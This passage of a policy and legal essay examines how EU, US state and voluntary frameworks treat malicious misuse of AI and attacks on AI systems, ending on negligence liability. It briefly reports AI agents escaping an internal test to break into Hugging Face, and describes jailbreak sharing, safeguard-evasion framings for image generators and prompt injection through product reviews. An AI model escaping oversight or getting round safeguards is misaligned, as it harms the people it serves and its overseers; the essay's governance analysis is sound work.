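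Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be able to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address several techniques specific to AI, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The word "unauthorised" covers an outsider who hides an instruction in a product review, but not a fraudster who uses a shop's chat window like any other customer. The Omnibus made Article 15's cybersecurity requirements easier to satisfy by treating systems as compliant if they meet the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products.

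Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates. The Omnibus also stops the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the defence of an AI-controlled robot against hackers will depend mainly on the machinery requirements and on general cybersecurity law.

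Even once they apply, the high-risk rules will not cover many everyday AI agents. The online shop's refund agent, for instance, does not appear to fall into any high-risk category. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They conclude that the Act gives "relatively little attention" to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it.

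### The most capable models in the EU

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which roughly means large-scale harms that arise from a model's advanced capabilities. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 55 does not depend on Article 3(13)'s notion of misuse, which makes sense because a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose from which a user could depart. The Act's recitals mention intentional misuse among the possible sources of systemic risk.

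The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply. It requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs
- loss of human control over a model

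Loss of control needs no malicious person, but the other three risks usually involve one. For weapons and cyberattacks, signatories must consider marginal risk, meaning whether the model makes the crime significantly easier to attempt or more damaging. The online shop's fraudster, with a few thousand fake customs notices, would fall well below the level of a systemic risk.

Signatories commit to describing scenarios for each risk, gathering outside evidence, testing the model, and modelling and estimating the risk. They then compare the result with criteria they set in advance and decide whether to go ahead. They must keep monitoring the risk after release. The AI Office largely leaves the choice of criteria to developers, but developers must explain their reasoning in a report to the Office. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

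The code's security rule exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. The theft would then add little risk, because the thief would gain little that the public does not already have. But the exemption compares general capabilities, and a model that is weaker overall could still be better at one dangerous task.

Article 2(8) of the Act also leaves uncertainty about testing before release. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test but escaped into the real world, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers such a test. The code's safety and security commitments, however, cover the whole life of a model.

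### The ban on "nudification"

The clearest EU rule about malicious users concerns sexual images. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs. When they replied to a woman's picture with a short request, Grok posted an altered version, often showing her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Some of the pictures were of children. The company first limited the feature to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In January, the European Commission began investigating X under the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act.

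According to Euronews (2026), EU law previously treated AI-generated sexual images mainly as problems of content, privacy and transparency. No single law prohibited the tools used to make them. The Digital Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

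A ban on apps intended for undressing people would have missed Grok, which is a general-purpose chatbot. The European Union therefore also bans the sale of general-purpose tools that meet two conditions. First, the tool's design or capabilities make the forbidden material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the material, taking account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that correct any misuse people observe or report.

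This wording makes the absence of safeguards one of the conditions of the ban, but does not directly order every provider to install them. In practice, a company whose image generator can produce realistic nudes must take preventive measures. Examples in Recital 12 include removing unsuitable material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abusive accounts and letting people report images. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

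The recital extends this to foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards. A provider should expect users to describe a nude as a medical illustration, or to ask the system to remove one piece of clothing at a time. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it on pornography has probably made a significant technical modification, but the regulation does not define the term. When users get past the safeguards, the corrections that the law expects depend partly on how the provider released the system. A company that runs the system on its own website can change the filter for everyone the same day, but it cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

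How reliable the safeguards must be is still uncertain. The binding text requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 abusive requests, a persistent user can still defeat it by trying repeatedly, as the fraudster did with the refund agent, and may then reuse the successful request on other photographs. The forbidden image would then be reproducible in the ordinary sense of the word. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

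The ban is also narrower than its public name suggests. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Many of the bikini pictures from Grok would therefore fall outside the ban on intimate images of adults, even though they were part of the scandal that preceded it. Organisations that merely use an AI system break the rule only if they use it to make the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people acting in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who uses an AI tool at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may be committing a crime under national law, but the AI Act targets the company that supplied the tool.

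In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's existing procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal to sell in the EU. The haste may explain some of the loose wording. Even so, the rule shows that lawmakers can hold a provider responsible for failing to prevent deliberate abuse by its users without requiring it to prevent every instance.

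### California and New York

Two US states have laws on the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds that the two define catastrophic risk identically. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to at least $1 billion in property damage, or to death or serious injury on a scale of about 50 people, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

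- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human intervention in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be a crime if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore covers people who misuse a model to build weapons, but it appears to cover hacking only when the model acts with little human intervention. If a gang uses a model to break into a hospital network and approves every step itself, the attack does not appear to meet the definition, even if patients die. If the gang gives one instruction and leaves an agent to work through the night, the same attack may qualify. The EU code does not have this gap, because its cyberattack category includes help to human attackers.

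The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and it excludes harm that a model causes together with other software unless the model contributed materially. These rules put the idea of marginal risk into law, but they don't settle the difficult case of a model that collects instructions from a hundred public papers, removes the errors and explains the result to a beginner. The complete explanation may not have been available in any similar form, even though each fact was already public.

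Gluck describes largely identical duties in the two states. The main ones apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. Neither law prescribes particular tests, and each developer sets its own danger thresholds. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. That use could include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

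The California and New York laws differ mostly in enforcement. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so bad publicity from a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

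### Voluntary standards and company policies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under the framework, trustworthy systems should be "secure and resilient", which includes resilience to adversarial use, abuse and misuse of a model or its data. Each organisation decides which attackers matter and how much risk to accept. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI is more specific, and its 12 risks include easier access to information about weapons, lower barriers to cyberattacks, and abusive images. A separate NIST draft, AI 800-1, focuses on misuse of the most capable models.

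ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. The organisation must assess how its systems' intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also treat the risks it identifies and check whether the treatment works. The standard does not specify whether foreseeable misuse includes crime, so an organisation could have its risk process certified without having considered attackers such as fraudsters.

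The leading developers have written their own policies for severe risks, and they revise them often. The 2025 versions all dealt with malicious users, but in different ways. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. The May 2025 version also required the company to protect such a model from theft by attackers including criminal groups and terrorists. It explicitly excluded the best-resourced state hackers who target the company specifically, and few standards or laws are as open about which attackers they leave out.

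OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold. It also separated safeguards against malicious users from those against a model that acts on its own. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also covered weapons and cyberattacks, and added harmful manipulation. OpenAI had just removed persuasion from its tracked areas because it preferred to handle it through other rules. A developer that signs the EU code has to assess manipulation even if its own policy does not cover it.

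These policies do not cover ordinary fraud, which companies usually prohibit in their terms of use. The new state laws make the policies more important, because they make voluntary commitments enforceable. California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This may also encourage companies to promise less, in vaguer terms that are harder to break.

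The table compares the standards, laws and policies according to the two malicious routes.

| Standard, law or policy | Malicious misuse by a user | Attack on the system | Main exclusion or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Unclear | Unclear | The definition does not mention crime |
| IEC 61508 | Included if reasonably foreseeable | Included if reasonably foreseeable | Threat analysis is only a recommendation |
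| ISO 14971 | Partly included | Included | Intentional misuse must be readily predictable |
| ISO 21448 | Excluded | Excluded | Another standard covers cyberattacks |
| Machinery Regulation | Apparently excluded | Included if reasonably foreseeable | Measures need only be proportionate and protect safety |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Probably included if reasonably foreseeable | Partly included | High-risk systems only, from December 2027 |
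| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Excluded | Included | Attackers must be unauthorised |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Included | Included | Most capable models and large-scale harms only |
| Nudification ban | Included | Not addressed | "Reliably prevent" has no settled meaning |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Included for weapons, limited for cyberattacks | Theft of unreleased models included | Very high damage threshold |
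| NIST framework | Included in general terms | Included | Voluntary, with no fixed limits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Unclear | Included | "Foreseeable misuse" may or may not include crime |
| Company policies of 2025 | Included for severe harms | Theft of models included | Each company sets its own thresholds |

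## Should risk frameworks have to cover malicious acts?

Standards bodies and lawmakers have mostly settled this question one product or one harm at a time. Many of the general arguments appear in comments that organisations sent to NIST about AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse, which it published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, so the commenters were arguing about good practice, although at least one warned that lawmakers might later make it compulsory.

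### Arguments for covering them

Many kinds of malicious misuse are predictable, even when nobody can predict who will commit them. The online shop's staff don't know which customers are fraudsters, but they can be fairly sure that someone will lie to get a refund, because people did so long before shops had AI agents. A framework meant to make organisations prepare for what they can foresee should cover such misuse. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, conceded this in its comments to NIST, even though it wanted lighter duties for developers of open models. It wrote that these developers would find it hard to anticipate every misuse but "can and should identify the most significant ones".

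SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, was more doubtful. It argued that methods for measuring misuse are still at an early stage, and that how much a developer can foresee depends on the kind of model and how openly the developer shares it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) similarly recommends separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The Center is part of ITIF, a US technology policy institute. These replies limit the argument but do not defeat it, because a framework can require the shop to prepare for false refund claims without requiring it to imagine every possible crime.

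Another argument for inclusion is cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same model, and each could spend €500 a year on a filter that blocks requests for fake customs notices, or €5 million a year in total. If the developer could build an equally good filter into the model for €1 million, leaving the job to the shops would make little sense.

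Calabresi was writing about accidents. The cheapest way to prevent a crime is for the criminal not to commit it, so applying the argument to crimes also requires assuming that the threat of punishment will not stop enough criminals. That assumption is safe for online fraud, where the culprit is often anonymous or in another country.

However, the principle does not always make the developer responsible. The AI Alliance used it to argue for narrower duties, asking NIST to "assign responsibility to the party best able to mitigate that risk", which it thought was often the deployer. This seems right for refund fraud, because the shop, unlike the developer, knows which parcels arrived. For hacking, the potential victim may be the one able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.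 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that ordinary good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. But a great many organisations would have to act, and some of them have neglected the basics for years. Someone has to compare the costs of prevention in each case, which they cannot do with a framework that leaves out malicious acts.

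Another reason to cover malicious acts is that a jailbreak that works on a model may work for everyone who uses that model. In a joint comment on the first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, explained that devising a good jailbreak can take specialist skill, but once someone publishes it, people without that skill can use it too. A company that runs its model centrally can also stop a jailbreak for everyone at once, but only if its staff are looking for jailbreaks.

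Ignoring attackers also makes the measured risk misleadingly low and can lead an organisation to choose the wrong design. For example, a shop might be deciding whether its agent should see only the order under discussion or be able to search every order.

| Expected loss per year | Agent sees one order | Agent searches all orders |
|---|---|---|
| From accidents | €8,000 | €5,000 |
| From malicious acts | €4,000 | €12,000 |
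| Total | €12,000 | €17,000 |

The search function costs €5,000 a year because it gives a hijacker far more to steal, but it appears to save €3,000 a year if the staff count only accidents.

Leaving out the second row has the same effect as entering zero, which is almost certainly a worse guess than the staff's estimate. Critics can reply that the estimate is also largely guesswork, and the long dispute over terrorism risk supports them. The staff could therefore enter a range and check whether their decision changes within it. Here, the search function is worth having only if it adds less than €3,000 to malicious losses, which is easier to judge than the exact amount.

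### The wrongdoer's responsibility

A common objection in principle is that the person who commits a crime is responsible for it, not the maker of a general-purpose tool. Few people think a hammer manufacturer should study how murderers behave, for example. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) compares a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which people can use as a weapon or hurt someone with through carelessness, and distinguishes it from a system built to do harm, which is more like a weapon.

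The objection assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that any share given to the developer reduces the criminal's. But a bank robber is no less guilty because the bank ought to have locked its vault. A risk framework, unlike a criminal trial, is for choosing precautions before anything happens, and a company can sensibly take precautions against acts for which it would deserve no blame. Whether it must compensate the victims is a separate legal question.

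The comparison with a hammer is also weaker when the developer runs the model on its own computers. A hammer's maker has no contact with it after the sale, but the developer's system processes every request, and the developer can close an abusive account. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer is in much the same position as the hammer's maker, but the developer can decide beforehand whether to publish the model.

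### What the developer cannot know

A different objection is that whether an output is harmful often depends on who asked for it and what they do with it. The best-known version is in the title of a 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*. A fraudster might send strangers the same customs notice that a shop sends to a customer who owes the fee, and nobody could tell the two uses apart by examining the model. The AI Alliance gave another example. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options is the same technical task as summarising threats from a terrorist organisation, but mistakes or misuse would have very different consequences.

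This is a strong argument against relying on the model alone for safety, but it does not follow that frameworks should ignore malicious people. If safety depends on the whole system, including its users, then anyone assessing that system needs to consider users who mean harm. François and colleagues, including Kapoor, describe safety as at least as much a property of the system as of the model. They add that the safety of the underlying model "remains crucial", and they include deliberate misuse among the risks they study.

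CDT and Data & Society also stressed context but concluded that developers should do more. They argued that misuse depends on which malicious people can reach a model, what they want, and what money and knowledge they have. They said developers should therefore consult social scientists, public health experts and the groups that abusers are likely to target.

Developers can also judge some requests with very little context. For example, they do not have to know a user's plans to refuse to make sexual images of children. The objection is strongest for ordinary material with many innocent uses, such as customs notices. In those cases, the deployer or the email provider may know more than the developer.

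### Costs to honest people

Safeguards can obstruct people who are trying to prevent harm, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on the long experience with freely available security tools. According to the agency, most security experts think these tools help defenders more than attackers, many of whom would get them anyway.

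Hugging Face recently used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

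Monitoring users for signs of misuse also affects their privacy. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, objected to NIST's suggestion that some safeguards might be worth having even if they reduced privacy. CDT (2025) accepted monitoring in its comments on the second draft, but opposed methods that would give developers indiscriminate access to conversations. It preferred techniques that show developers only anonymised, aggregated information. Such techniques may be good at revealing a new type of fraud but would be less useful for finding the person committing it.

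Filters can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. CDT and Data & Society cited evidence that automated data filtering often removes a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. If a tool for detecting intimate images had the same fault, it could work poorly for some of the people most often targeted by intimate image abuse. The remedy is to weigh such harms when choosing a safeguard. A framework that covered only accidents would not prevent them, because companies would still block users but would not have to assess the effects.

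### Small and open developers

A developer with ten employees cannot hire people to study biological weapons, as a large company can. The AI Alliance argued that inconsistent rules can impose costs that small companies cannot afford, which could leave the market to the largest ones. It also objected that NIST wanted developers to be able to monitor use, change a model's behaviour and withdraw access after release. Developers cannot do these things for a model that people have downloaded. In *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, TechFreedom complains that the draft ignored the benefits of open models and asks NIST to weigh marginal risks against benefits.

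In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) suggested instead that developers' duties should depend on how capable their models are. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models of the size the draft described, few if any of which posed serious risks. They recommended the most extensive measures only for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that California and New York later adopted. Developers of less capable models could consider fewer threats in less detail and would not need a safety case.

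Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to treat open developers differently, but sometimes more strictly. They proposed assessing highly capable models more extensively before release, because nobody can recall a published model. They also thought developers should not openly release a model more capable than all existing ones. The AI Alliance wanted to relieve open developers of duties they could not perform after release, while Schuett and colleagues wanted them to do some of that work beforehand. The two proposals are partly compatible, since an open developer can test a model before release even if it cannot monitor it afterwards, but they conflict when testing shows that the model is dangerous.

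### Will attackers simply switch to another model?

Even if a developer can cheaply prevent misuse of its own model, doing so may not prevent any crimes if attackers can use another model. This objection fully succeeds only if the other model is available, nearly as good for the crime and not much harder to use, and attackers know about it. The developer's safeguards would then inconvenience honest customers without reducing crime.

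The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that attackers have alternatives. As Martin reports, the agency attributes the low cost of recent attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models that companies run on their own computers. The hacking software, which security testers originally used to look for weaknesses, directs an AI model through an attack. It works faster and searches more thoroughly than people working without it, adjusts immediately after a failure, and is cheap to run on a large scale. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness among those the attackers exploited. It also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that this might change.

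A company's safeguards don't affect attackers who download another developer's open model, but if attackers buy resold access to the company's own model, it can look for the reseller's accounts and close them. Some attackers may buy resold access because they find the open models inferior, although stolen access could also just be cheap. The NCSC's published findings do not show how many attacks used each.

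A weaker model is good enough for many crimes, such as the fraud with customs notices, but in advanced hacking the strongest models can do things that the alternatives cannot. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.

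Other measurements give similar gaps. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched one from November 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, matched a closed model from June.

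Open-weight models seem to trail the leading models by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI put the general gap at four months on average in the first part of 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer that relied on these figures would probably underestimate how long its safeguards against hacking can matter.

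### What a delay of six months is worth

A few months can matter a great deal in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, have since broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a way in. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model with this ability by about the middle of 2027.

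Delaying attackers' access to a new ability is most valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose a new hacking ability costs victims €1 million a month until defenders finish repairs that take 12 months at full speed. If attackers get it immediately, victims lose €12 million. If attackers get it six months late and defenders work at full speed in the meantime, six months of repairs remain and the loss falls to €6 million. If defenders work at half speed while they wait, nine months of repairs remain and the loss is €9 million. If they do nothing while they wait, victims still lose €12 million, but six months later.

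In general, the loss is proportional to D − sL, where D is the months of repairs needed, L is the length of the delay in months, and s is the defenders' speed during the delay as a share of full speed. If D − sL is negative, the loss is zero. If defenders work at full speed (s = 1), shortening the delay from ten months to four raises the loss from €2 million to €8 million. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a similar warning from AISI that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

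Some evidence suggests that defenders do use the time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies that maintain the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

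But a fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. This worked for six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. A six-month delay therefore helps an organisation that updates its software within days much more than one that takes a year.

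The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the delay makes a dramatic difference. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A large number of serious software flaws then came to light in October. Lambert still largely defends his argument but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

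A weakness in his comparison is that by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders had already spent months finding and fixing flaws, some of them with the help of Mythos. A quiet September could mean either that the danger was always small or that the delay had worked. Telling which would require knowing what would have happened in April without the delay, which nobody knows.

Safeguards can also reduce harm even when many attackers switch to another model. Suppose 100 people want help with a hacking task, and half of them would succeed with the best model. If it refuses them all, perhaps 40 give up and 60 turn to an open model, with which 30% succeed. Successful attacks fall from 50 to 18. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection holds only if nearly everyone switches and does nearly as well afterwards.

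The people who give up are more likely to be opportunists than experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The law firm also reports Anthropic's evidence that AI has let relatively unskilled people work at the level of far more capable ones. If so, deterring opportunists matters more than it did when they could do little damage.

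A shared framework weakens the objection further, because attackers have fewer alternatives if every leading developer takes similar precautions. However, the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which may not follow US guidance.

Even if the objection were completely right about misuse, it would give no reason to leave attacks on AI systems out of a risk framework, because an attacker cannot switch to a free model elsewhere. Someone who wants the addresses held by the online shop has to get them from the shop's agent or another of its systems.

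### One framework or two?

People who agree that frameworks should cover malicious acts disagree about whether the same framework should also cover accidents and other harms. NIST's first draft dealt only with deliberate misuse and left out bias, discrimination and false answers. CDT and Data & Society called this a significant mistake. They pointed out that malicious people can exploit a model's biases, for example to produce material that encourages violence against minorities. They also argued that developers cannot understand misuse without understanding whom it harms, since abusers who make sexual images without consent disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. EPIC agreed that a misuse framework would be less effective if it did not address bias.

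CDT later moderated its position in its comments on the second draft. It accepted that one document could not practically cover every risk, including accidental harm, and thanked NIST for making the limits explicit. It added that leaving a risk out of the guidance should not deter developers from dealing with it. Many of NIST's recommendations, such as testing a model before release and watching for harm afterwards, would also help with other risks.

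Schuett and colleagues proposed that developers should distinguish between safety and security incidents when reporting them, because the two usually have different risk profiles and need different treatment. They also wanted developers to report near misses, in which harm could have happened but did not.

It is probably best to start from a single list of unacceptable losses, as Young and Leveson's method does, but to estimate separately how likely accidents and malicious people are to cause them. With two lists, the shop's staff might not notice that a measure against one cause made the other worse. Allowing a report to be labelled as both an attack and an accident would also help with cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which was an attack for one company and an accident for the other.

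### Disagreements about principle and scope

The table shows the main changes that five groups of commenters requested. The AI Alliance, SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation, and Schuett and colleagues were responding to the first draft.

| Commenter | Main requests to NIST | Effect on developers' duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | Share duties with deployers, measure marginal risk, and adapt the guidance to open models | Narrower |
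| SIIA | Ask only for what is technically feasible, and cover everyone from developer to user | Narrower |
| Center for Data Innovation | Separate predictable from context-dependent risks, treat open and closed models differently, and add incident reporting and risks from groups of agents | Narrower in some ways, wider in others |
| Schuett and colleagues | Demand most from the most capable models, and require safety cases for them | Wider for a few developers, narrower for most |
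| CDT, in 2024 with Data & Society and alone in 2025 | Consider bias and social context, use independent experts, and protect privacy | Wider |

None of them asked NIST to leave malicious users out. Their objections about cost, privacy, openness and the division of work concern how far the duty should extend. So does the argument about context, unless it is taken to mean that developers can never recognise misuse. Only two objections, if correct, would show that frameworks should not have to cover malicious acts at all. One is that the wrongdoer alone is responsible, but responsibility for taking precautions is different from blame for the act. The other is that attackers will always find an equally good substitute, which is true of some crimes but not others.

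The agreement may be less impressive than it looks. People who thought developers should ignore misuse had little reason to help NIST improve a document about preventing it, and companies risk little by supporting voluntary guidance. According to the AI Alliance, NIST adopted many of the Alliance's recommendations in the second draft. SIIA warned that lawmakers had begun writing NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado did in its AI act. Companies that accept a broad duty as good practice may well argue for a much narrower one when a regulator can fine them for neglecting it.

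## When is an organisation liable for someone else's crime?

The victims of a crime can sue the company whose product the criminal used. They usually claim negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. A company can be negligent without intending the crime or even knowing about it. Criminal liability generally requires more. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that under UK law an accessory to a crime must intend to assist or encourage it. A shop that carelessly lets a fraudster use its AI agent is therefore not the fraudster's accomplice, but it might still owe the victims compensation.

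### The four steps of a negligence claim

Suppose the online shop's agent obeys an instruction hidden in a product review and sends a customer's address to an outsider, who burgles the house. To win a negligence claim against the shop, the customer has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the burglar's crime makes each harder to prove.

Duty means the shop had to take care to protect this customer. People must generally avoid endangering others through their own actions, but they have no general duty to protect others from criminals. In *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court explained that people may ordinarily assume that others will obey the law. It listed exceptions for defendants who had a special relationship with someone involved, created an unusual temptation and opportunity for crime, or voluntarily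 took on the duty. The customer has a good argument that the shop owed a duty, because it collected the address and gave the agent access to it. A stranger who receives a fake customs notice has a weaker argument because they never dealt with the shop.

Breach means that the shop took less care than a reasonable shop would have. When the danger is a crime, this depends largely on how foreseeable the crime was and how easily the shop could have prevented it. The shop could easily have given the agent no way to contact strangers, which helps the customer's case.

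Causation has two parts. The customer must show that the burglary would probably not have happened without the shop's carelessness, which is difficult if the burglar could have found the address elsewhere. This test resembles the question of marginal risk. A court must also decide whether the burglar's choice was an intervening act, meaning one so separate from the shop's carelessness that the shop should not be liable for the result.

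Damage means a kind of loss that courts compensate. They readily compensate for injuries and stolen property, but often refuse negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, the kind most fraud victims suffer. If the customer wins, a US jury may divide the damages between the burglar and the shop according to their fault. But the shop may be the only one the customer can find, or the only one with any money.

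### The American rules on inviting crime

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US law called Restatements, which judges often follow but do not have to. Under section 302 of the second Restatement of Torts, reproduced in Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020), an act can be negligent because of the foreseeable risk that a third person will do something harmful. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449*, if the likelihood of a crime is what makes the conduct negligent, the crime does not excuse the careless party. For example, a hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk can still be liable for a resulting theft, because the risk of theft is what makes leaving them there negligent.

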